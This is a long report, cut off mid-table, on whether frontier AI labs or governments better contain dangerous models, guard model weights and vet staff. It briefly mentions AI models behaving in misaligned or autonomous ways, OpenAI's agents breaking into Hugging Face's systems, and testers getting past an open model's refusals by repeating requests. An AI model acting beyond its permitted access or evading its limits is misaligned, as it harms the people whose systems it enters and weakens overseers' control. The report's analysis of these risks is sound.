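# Frontier AI labs as a safeguard: how companies and governments compare at containing dangerous AI, keeping secrets and vetting staff

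## Frontier labs, their secrets and the question of who should hold them

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale, which would leave them vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. A day later the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

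The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In their joint statement about cryptography, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and had been promptly reported to the US government. If the rating is right, two private companies held knowledge that a hostile intelligence service would badly want, and such a service could have breached their defences.

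Both are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Only a few organisations can build or run the most capable models. Some people regard this concentration as a protection in itself, because these companies employ the specialists who best understand what the models can do and how to restrain them. Others reply that companies guard secrets poorly and vet their staff lightly, and that governments, with their security clearances and counter-intelligence services, do both better.

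### Who builds the most capable models, and why so few do

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, and the two have competed closely since 2023, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google, through its Google DeepMind laboratory, and Meta compete with them, as does xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which his rocket company SpaceX now owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published rules for handling severe risks from their models. They include Microsoft, Amazon and the chip-maker NVIDIA, along with smaller developers such as Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver. No Chinese developer is on the list, though China has several capable ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic pointed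 out in December that American labs are not the only capable ones.

The cost of computing power keeps the number of frontier labs small. Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense, and the company has committed more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts all of Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. In 2025 Anthropic took in $4.59 billion and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Anyone following the same path needs backers willing to carry losses of that size for years.

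Skilled people are expensive too. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in a single quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds of it in shares and options, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. A newcomer has to outbid that with shares that may never be worth anything.

Data is harder to price. One indication is the $1.5 billion copyright settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors, which a court approved in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, names data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

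None of these barriers is sure to last. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reported in late November that both companies already face new competition from openly available models. An analyst quoted there expects a race to win over customers before models become interchangeable.

### What the labs hold

The most valuable files in a frontier lab hold its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it processes information and what it produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explained that a thief avoids the cost of training. The thief can also drop the safeguards that the developer applies when it sells access. Running the model still takes computers, but far fewer than training it did.

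Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind a model, including training methods, research results and knowledge of which ideas failed. They can leave a company in a document or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs, and securing the model's weights does not protect them. Their value may well be rising. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and a rival that learns such a technique can use it on its own model. Mint reported that employees of AI companies change jobs often, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential material.

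A competitor can also copy a model's abilities from outside through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This requires only a customer account. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint's report on the prospectus said that some of them were likely other AI labs distilling Anthropic's models.

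Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so that outside researchers can study them and businesses can run them on their own machines. These developers cannot recall the copies or watch what people do with them, and a skilled user can retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

Containment means keeping a model and its use within the limits its developer has set. Part of this is security for the weights, which METR defines as measures to stop unauthorised people from accessing them. METR separately defines deployment mitigations, which restrict who may use a model and what it will do for them, to stop unauthorised use of its dangerous abilities. All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 count had written deployment mitigations into their policies, and eleven had included security for the weights. Containment also has to cover what the model does of its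 own accord, for instance when it runs as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

After using unreleased AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the findings among their own staff, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their testing methods, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They also began strengthening safeguards in the models their customers and employees use, to prevent anyone from using them to devise new attacks on widely used encryption. This work combines ordinary secrecy with a technical problem in AI, and the two require different skills.

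### What "safeguard" can mean

People who call the concentration of capability a safeguard do not always have the same danger in mind.

People who call frontier labs a safeguard often mean that the labs keep dangerous abilities out of malicious hands. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos Preview to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of what the model could do, according to Financial Express's account of the company's prospectus. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released models with extra protections in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This kind of safeguard fails when the wrong person gets access, whether through theft, deception or an open-weight release.

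Others mean that the AI itself stays under control. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Anthropic put the problem first among the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, warning that its models have behaved, and may behave again, in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Secrecy is little help against this, because a model can misbehave without any spy or criminal being involved. The people best placed to notice are those who trained it.

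Another argument is that a handful of developers is few enough for someone to oversee. The cryptography affair gives this some support. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and signals intelligence, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not answer AFP's inquiry about it. If the report is accurate, officials worried about a line of research had only two companies to contact, where a dispersed industry might have meant contacting many more. But the companies' joint statement defended such research and appeared to confirm that they were continuing it, which suggests that officials can easily reach a few companies without having authority over them.

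Having few developers also means that few people make the decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh its shareholders' gains against a stated public purpose. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The company has said that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. How reassuring that is depends on whether outsiders can check what the people in control are doing.

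Theft of the weights would damage all of these protections at once. It would give the model's abilities to new people, free the model from its developer's restraints and create another operator whom nobody oversees. The protections can also conflict with each other. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, which would improve oversight but also give spies more people to approach. Concentration can also weaken security. Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that having so much value in a handful of AI companies makes them bigger targets.

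### Startups and established companies

Critics of the labs often frame their case as one against startups, a term that needs some care. In June 2026, when Anthropic was valued at close to a trillion dollars, Fortune (2026) described it as a startup "if it can be called such a thing". AFP was still calling OpenAI and Anthropic "start-ups" that December.

Both companies are large by valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and its share sale that November valued it at around $1.5 trillion. When the first day's trading closed on 19 November, its issued shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Including shares the company has promised but not yet issued, the figure was $1.8 trillion. A week later the price had fallen back to roughly its starting point. OpenAI, which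 remains private, has reportedly sought new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The labs are startups in the sense that matters for security because they are young and growing fast. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and a year later it had about 40 people in one San Francisco office. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. A company growing at that rate has to write its security rules, hire people to enforce them and vet thousands of newcomers all at once, while competing to release the next model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable headcount, but Mint's report includes it among the companies that have quickly added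 thousands of staff.

Microsoft (founded in 1975), Google (1998) and Meta (2004, as Facebook) had large security departments long before anyone spoke of frontier labs. That experience should help, though it is easy to overrate. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised a Financial Times investigation in which the biggest technology companies were still catching up with spying by hostile governments. Meta now houses its most advanced AI work in a building that its other staff cannot enter. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China, a theft that Google's mature security department had failed to prevent.

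The two groups also overlap. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic rents much of its computing from them and from Microsoft. A young lab's security therefore depends partly on how well older companies protect their data centres.

### The two questions

The arguments depend on who knows how to contain dangerous AI and who can keep secrets and vet people. Containment requires understanding what a model can do, how to limit it, and how to tell when the limits are failing. Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to sensitive work. Counter-intelligence services have the relevant experience in secrecy and vetting. The threats they deal with can come from insiders, people with legitimate access who take, leak or sabotage what they can reach. In the autumn of 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee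 with planting a listening device in a company meeting room.

A lab may understand its models better than anyone and still hire a spy, and a ministry may guard model weights perfectly without having one official who could recognise a model evading its limits. The experts whom the Financial Times consulted in December wanted the labs to work more closely with the US government because it has specialist expertise and classified intelligence about foreign capabilities. Anthropic similarly called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires cooperation between government and industry. Neither response settles who should be in charge when the government and the labs disagree, as the NSA and the companies apparently did over the cryptography research.

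## The argument for keeping dangerous AI in a few companies

People who would leave the companies in charge seldom set out their reasoning from start to finish. Pieced together from what several of them have written and said, it has four premises:

1. Only a few organisations can build the most dangerous AI systems.
2. Those organisations can withhold the systems, or limit who uses them and for what.
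3. They understand the systems better than anyone else does, including governments.
4. They have reason to act responsibly.

If all four are true, dangerous AI is safer with a handful of companies than with either fifty companies or officials who would have to learn the subject first. Hardly anyone defends all four with equal conviction, and the people who defend one sometimes supply evidence against another.

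### Who has argued what

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping powerful AI scarce and withholding it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep powerful AI away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments have tried to do with enriched uranium. The comparison depends on the chips that run frontier models. Few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them because they are physical objects. A government that knows where the chips are has a good idea of who could build a dangerous model.

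On withholding, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the publication of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, since published weights can't be recalled. They would like an international agreement against publishing any model with an expert virologist's skills. They expect much less of security against rival states. They think stopping a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers in most American AI companies. So they call for security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who believe that AI should be free. A Chinese spy's success against a frontier lab would be evidence against the general claim that companies keep secrets well, but it would not refute this narrower one.

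Schmidt is also the best-known advocate of the view that the companies understand AI better than governments do. In May 2023 he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that nobody in government could get it right, Futurism reported. He said this although he had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that the United States spend $40 billion on the technology (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). Schmidt complained that governments make early rules too restrictive. He preferred an agreement among the main companies to avoid what he called a "race to the bottom".

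Two years later his position had shifted somewhat. With Hendrycks and Wang, he proposed that governments run mandatory tests of AI models' safeguards before release, because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. The three still opposed licensing, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Together, these positions suggest that the claim about understanding is half right. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes both a lab's knowledge of its model and a weapons agency's knowledge of which answers would help someone build a weapon.

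The premise that the companies will behave responsibly has the least support. In 2023 Schmidt hoped they would agree among themselves. By 2025 he and his co-authors wanted the law to presume a developer partly responsible whenever someone used its system to cause great harm, for example by making a weapon of mass destruction. They would have little need for such a rule if they trusted the companies' goodwill.

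### Why fewer holders might mean fewer leaks

Each extra organisation that holds a dangerous model makes a leak more likely, and one leak is enough to let the model out. If each holder had a 5% chance of leaking its model in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.95^n for n holders. That is 14% for three holders and 64% for twenty. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real yearly risk.

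This calculation leaves out Phil Venables's point that concentration makes each company a bigger target. A single company does better than three only if its yearly risk stays below 14%. If the attackers who would have gone after three companies all target one, and each group is as likely to succeed as before, that company has a 95% chance of surviving each of three campaigns, so its yearly risk is again 14%. Concentration then reduces the risk only if the single company defends itself better, perhaps by pooling three security budgets, or if some attackers give up.

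The risk of a leak also builds up over time, so limiting the number of holders is a more reliable way to delay a leak than to prevent one. If each holder has a 5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 23% with a single holder and 54% with three.

Real labs also differ from the ones in the example. Several rent computers from the same few suppliers, so a flaw at one supplier could expose them together. Shared weaknesses make simultaneous leaks more likely, though they lower the chance that at least one lab leaks in a given year. Newcomers with small security teams raise the chance of at least one leak, and a developer that deliberately publishes its weights makes one certain, however careful the others are.

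### Why fewer competitors might take more care

Another danger is that companies in a race will skimp on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

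The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases lowering safety only makes disaster likelier, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

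Extra teams also always add to the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. When each team knows only its own, extra teams can raise or lower the danger. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and if capability matters a lot in the race, a weak team seldom beats many competitors, so adding teams can make the outcome safer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

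In the simplest version of the formula, the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) appear only as a product, so two teams are exactly as dangerous as four teams with half the enmity. Having few companies therefore doesn't make the race safe if they are hostile enough to each other. The model also assumes that only the winner gets a prize, which may overstate how much coming first is worth in AI. It doesn't cover leaks either. Keeping weights secret reduces the number of organisations that hold a given AI model, but not the number of companies racing to build the next one.

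### What happened when companies withheld a model

The best test so far of withholding a dangerous model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. This limited release gave defenders the tool before attackers had anything like it. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both the existing users and the government.

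That second worry affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for the restriction. If computing power was short, the company could not have sold the model widely at once, whether or not it was being cautious. The restriction did cost Anthropic revenue, though, because many customers would have paid for a model with such abilities.

Anthropic restricted its next generation more selectively, releasing two models with identical weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is open to the public but has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. Anthropic held back general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading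 of the company's own account. This arrangement lets millions of people use the model for ordinary work, but a thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, because the classifiers are not part of the weights. As a company gets better at limiting use this way, more depends on keeping the weights secure.

A company can withhold only its own models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and developers could buy access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, named both models as responsible for some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, a Developments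 Today article that drew on Ars Technica's report of the institute's findings, concluded that abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview might already be emerging in other leading models. OpenAI had its own safeguards, so the release did not undo all of Anthropic's caution. But a lab gains little by holding back unless the other labs at its level, which it does not control, hold back too.

### How soon open-weight models follow

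Developers of open-weight models are the larger difficulty, because most of them do not intend to withhold anything. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They do it by asking how long ago the best closed model scored as well as the best open one does at its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, and AISI's study give these figures:

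| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | cyber ability, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | cyber ability, open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

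All five lags are under a year. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure for cyber ability is at the top of AISI's newer range, and Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly between 2025 and 2026.

The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Testers gave it 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. They also had it attack a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Safeguards hardly slowed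 the testers. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

The closed labs have a larger lead in other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and it helped with attacks without refusing. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well short of the best American models.

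These findings are compatible with a lag of months. The best closed models improved so sharply in April 2026 that a model only a few months behind can still be much weaker. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. Public benchmarks, the standard tests that anyone can run, may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimated that they do so by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's figure for general ability from four months to seven or eight, about what both groups found for cyber.

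Withholding a model therefore gives defenders between a few months and perhaps a year, which AISI calls preparation time. This time is useful when the defence is a software repair, provided that the repair reaches people. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the hole, and an open model can now help them do so. The time may be less useful against biological threats, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in six months by sending out an update. AISI also cautions that its results support no conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

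In the 2023 interview in which he asked for the companies to set the limits, Schmidt himself predicted that the technology would become broadly available very quickly and that the problem would then get much worse.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole strategy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think societies can manage AI much as they have managed earlier general-purpose technologies. They consider it unworkable to limit powerful AI to a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, even the high cost of training is insignificant for a state or a rich organisation, and malicious developers would ignore any licence.

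They also think the attempt would do harm. If thousands of products run on the same model, one weakness exposes them all. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s through machines running Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on a few companies to keep models locked up has few other defenses when the weights leak. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research requires, so outsiders cannot check a lab's work for mistakes.

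Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. This means AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. These measures work wherever the danger comes from, including a leak or a foreign developer.

This argument depends heavily on whether chips really resemble uranium. The pair's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues think chips are that bottleneck. The evidence partly supports each side. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, the United States has roughly 16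 times China's AI computing power. Researchers estimate that this should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but the actual gap is about six and a half months, partly because of distillation. Limited access to chips does hold rivals back, but by about a year or less, a much weaker effect than that of uranium controls.

The two camps partly agree on restricting access. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to give society time to strengthen itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may help in the short run, and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. The camps still disagree about open-weight release, which Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage while staying ready to change course.

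Their own account of Washington weakens the case for resilience, however. Resilience needs laws and money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the federal government's record on it underwhelming. A company can withhold a model in an afternoon. So restriction has value even to someone who prefers resilience, as long as somebody uses the months gained to build it. The risk is that withholding a model makes that work look less urgent.

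Supporters of open models add that people also use them to defend against attacks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thought this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. His argument is stronger where the defender is slow or poor. Hugging Face is neither, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way.

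### The objection from private power

Even a company that guards its models perfectly is an unelected body deciding who may use them. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US military from using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House rejected any limits and banned the model from military use. Some readers will see a company restraining a government that wanted to watch people and automate killing, while others will see executives claiming a veto over an elected government's defence policy. Both descriptions fit. The trouble with relying on private restraint is that whether it protects the public depends on the views of whoever runs the company at the time.

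Supporters can answer that the government won that dispute, and that a few visible companies are easier to supervise than hundreds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about monitoring but fear the result, because they see preventing small groups from amassing power as a large part of making AI safe. They are just as uneasy about officials who could license models and control what researchers publish. They would rather have several regulators and more competition, including from open models, but a dangerous open model cannot be taken back once it is released.

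Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no compromise removes this tension. Central control might help contain an otherwise unstoppable AI, but it worsens the abuses of power that they consider far more likely. People have reason to accept the power of a few companies if they expect frontier models to become as dangerous as biological weapons, but not if they expect the models to resemble the internet.

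Companies that warn against open-weight models also have a financial interest in doing so, because those models are their cheapest competition. AISI paid about $85 for each long run on its simulated networks with either of two Claude models, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The newsletter that reported the White House dispute raised the concern that compulsory testing before release could help the leading labs shut out open developers. The companies' warnings may still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to prefer measurements from bodies such as AISI, which sells no models.

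### Commercial pressure

In remarks that MIT Sloan published, Schmidt asked how anyone would get the heads of companies "driven by revenue" to agree on anything, though his own 2023 proposal depended on such agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues add that testing and monitoring use computing power that could otherwise speed up a lab's next model, so a company under pressure is always tempted to cut them. Some employees have said that their own companies put speed ahead of security.

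The short lag makes this pressure worse. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On that view, a lab that spends three months on extra safety work loses a third or more of the national advantage. The same figure also supports the opposite conclusion, that a lead rivals would erase within a year isn't worth large risks to extend. A company will probably prefer whichever conclusion helps it raise its next round of funding.

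Outside checks could replace some of the missing incentive. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government task force test their models before release, with few or no guardrails, for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. This testing is feasible because so few companies develop the leading American models that one team can cover them. But the companies agreed voluntarily and could withdraw. The White House's later framework for reviewing cyber risks is also voluntary, and according to The Next Web it applies only to certain closed models, so developers that publish their weights for anyone to download do not face this review before release.

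## The argument that states protect secrets better

The opposing argument starts with the thieves. Its supporters accept that a company can cope with criminals and careless employees. They think the attackers who most want frontier models are foreign intelligence services, and that only another state can keep those out. The argument has four premises:

1. The most serious attackers are states.
2. Only a state has the means to stop them, such as classified intelligence about their methods, powers to investigate, the threat of prison and armed protection.
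3. Companies racing each other underinvest in security.
4. The state would do better, and should therefore take over at least the security.

Who attacks, what defence requires and how much companies spend on it are empirical questions, although much of the evidence is secret. The last premise is only partly empirical. Anyone can examine governments' record of keeping and losing secrets, but no record can settle whether a government should have the power that comes with guarding the labs.

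### A view from inside OpenAI

The best-known version of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on controlling AI more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his claim that the company treated his request for outside comments on a safety document as a leak. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He also launched an investment fund focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He therefore wrote with first-hand knowledge of one lab, but also with a grievance and a financial interest in AI's importance.

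In his essay on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he described what he had seen and heard across the labs. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartmentalisation (giving each person only the information their task requires). Staff stored sensitive material on online services that were easy to hack and talked about their work at San Francisco parties. Friends told him that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had emailed nearly everyone named on a Google paper about its Gemini model to offer them a senior job.

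In other parts of the essay, Aschenbrenner inferred what China could do to the labs from what intelligence services had done to other targets, such as breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and stealing 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. That theft shows how capable state attackers are, but it is also evidence against the idea that states protect secrets better.

He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China, and he thought these algorithmic insights would be worth having at least ten times as much computing power. The two years ended in June 2026, and the public cannot tell whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese models have stayed within months of theirs. Leaks would explain that, but so would distillation, published research and Chinese inventions.

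Aschenbrenner argues that competition leads companies to underinvest in security even when no one is careless. If security measures slow a lab by 10%, adopting them alone puts it behind its competitors, but if every lab adopts them, none loses ground to the others and the country keeps its lead. He compared keeping 90% of America's progress with keeping none of it because China steals everything.

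Suppose instead that the labs would make 100 units of progress in a year and 20% of it would leak, leaving the country with an advantage of 80 units. If security measures cut progress to 90 units, the labs would have to reduce leaks to about 11% to break even. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why slowing research for security is clearly worth it when theft is severe and much less clearly so when it is modest.

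### What Gladstone AI's interviews add

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on far more testimony. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They wanted to know how the United States could build and protect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at everything, if the government decided to back such a project.

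The Harrises' most direct evidence comes from a visit to a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators. The group identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would disable the $2 billion site, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions would block the simplest version of the attack. The Harrises also watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the computer running it. This is a real weakness, but working out a small model's design is far from copying a frontier model's weights.

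A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. He said colleagues had reported both, but managers left them unfixed for months. If his account is accurate, it is much better evidence that labs underinvest in security than general complaints about Silicon Valley culture are.

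The report's most quoted claim is that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. This is based on the judgement of a former defence official with long experience in counter-intelligence and on statements from people inside the labs. Earlier interviewees had said that state attackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Readers can't check these statements because the sources are unnamed and parts of the report are blacked out.

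The argument combines claims of different strength. Public cases show that Chinese hackers have targeted OpenAI's staff and that an engineer stole AI secrets from Google. At least one intelligence service probably has a source in one of the labs, but it is a stronger claim that every lab has such a source, and an even stronger one that weights are regularly stolen. Harris and Harris recommend assuming that China already knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets, while admitting that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. This is a planning assumption, not a finding, and it is prudent because a defender who wrongly assumes there is a spy loses less than one who wrongly assumes there is none.

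### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee heard similar warnings, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden's White House on AI, said counter-intelligence now has to cover a broader range of targets, especially private companies.

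H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, told the committee that American counter-intelligence had lagged far behind the threat because the response to the September 2001 attacks had drawn resources away from it. His testimony supports the premise that states are the serious attackers and complicates the premise that the state has unique abilities. The government may have legal powers and classified knowledge that no company can match, but it may not have used them to protect the labs. The White House has since told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counter-intelligence framework for it.

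In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute think tank, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that shortages of capital, talent and chips push China towards illegitimate methods. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Washington treats a national security problem as a matter of corporate compliance. If a foreign military were operating on American soil, he said, "we would not ask our companies to fund their own defense", according to Fox News' *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*.

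The agreement between officials from both parties deserves some weight because they have seen classified evidence that outsiders have not. But former security officials are also inclined to see security problems, and the House testimony that Defense One reported included no new case of theft from a frontier lab.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Everyone quoted so far thinks the labs are vulnerable to hostile states. They draw different conclusions from this, and the conclusions need different premises.

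| Conclusion | What the state does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets standards | Requires a level of security and checks that companies meet it | Companies underinvest when left alone, and officials can tell good security from bad |
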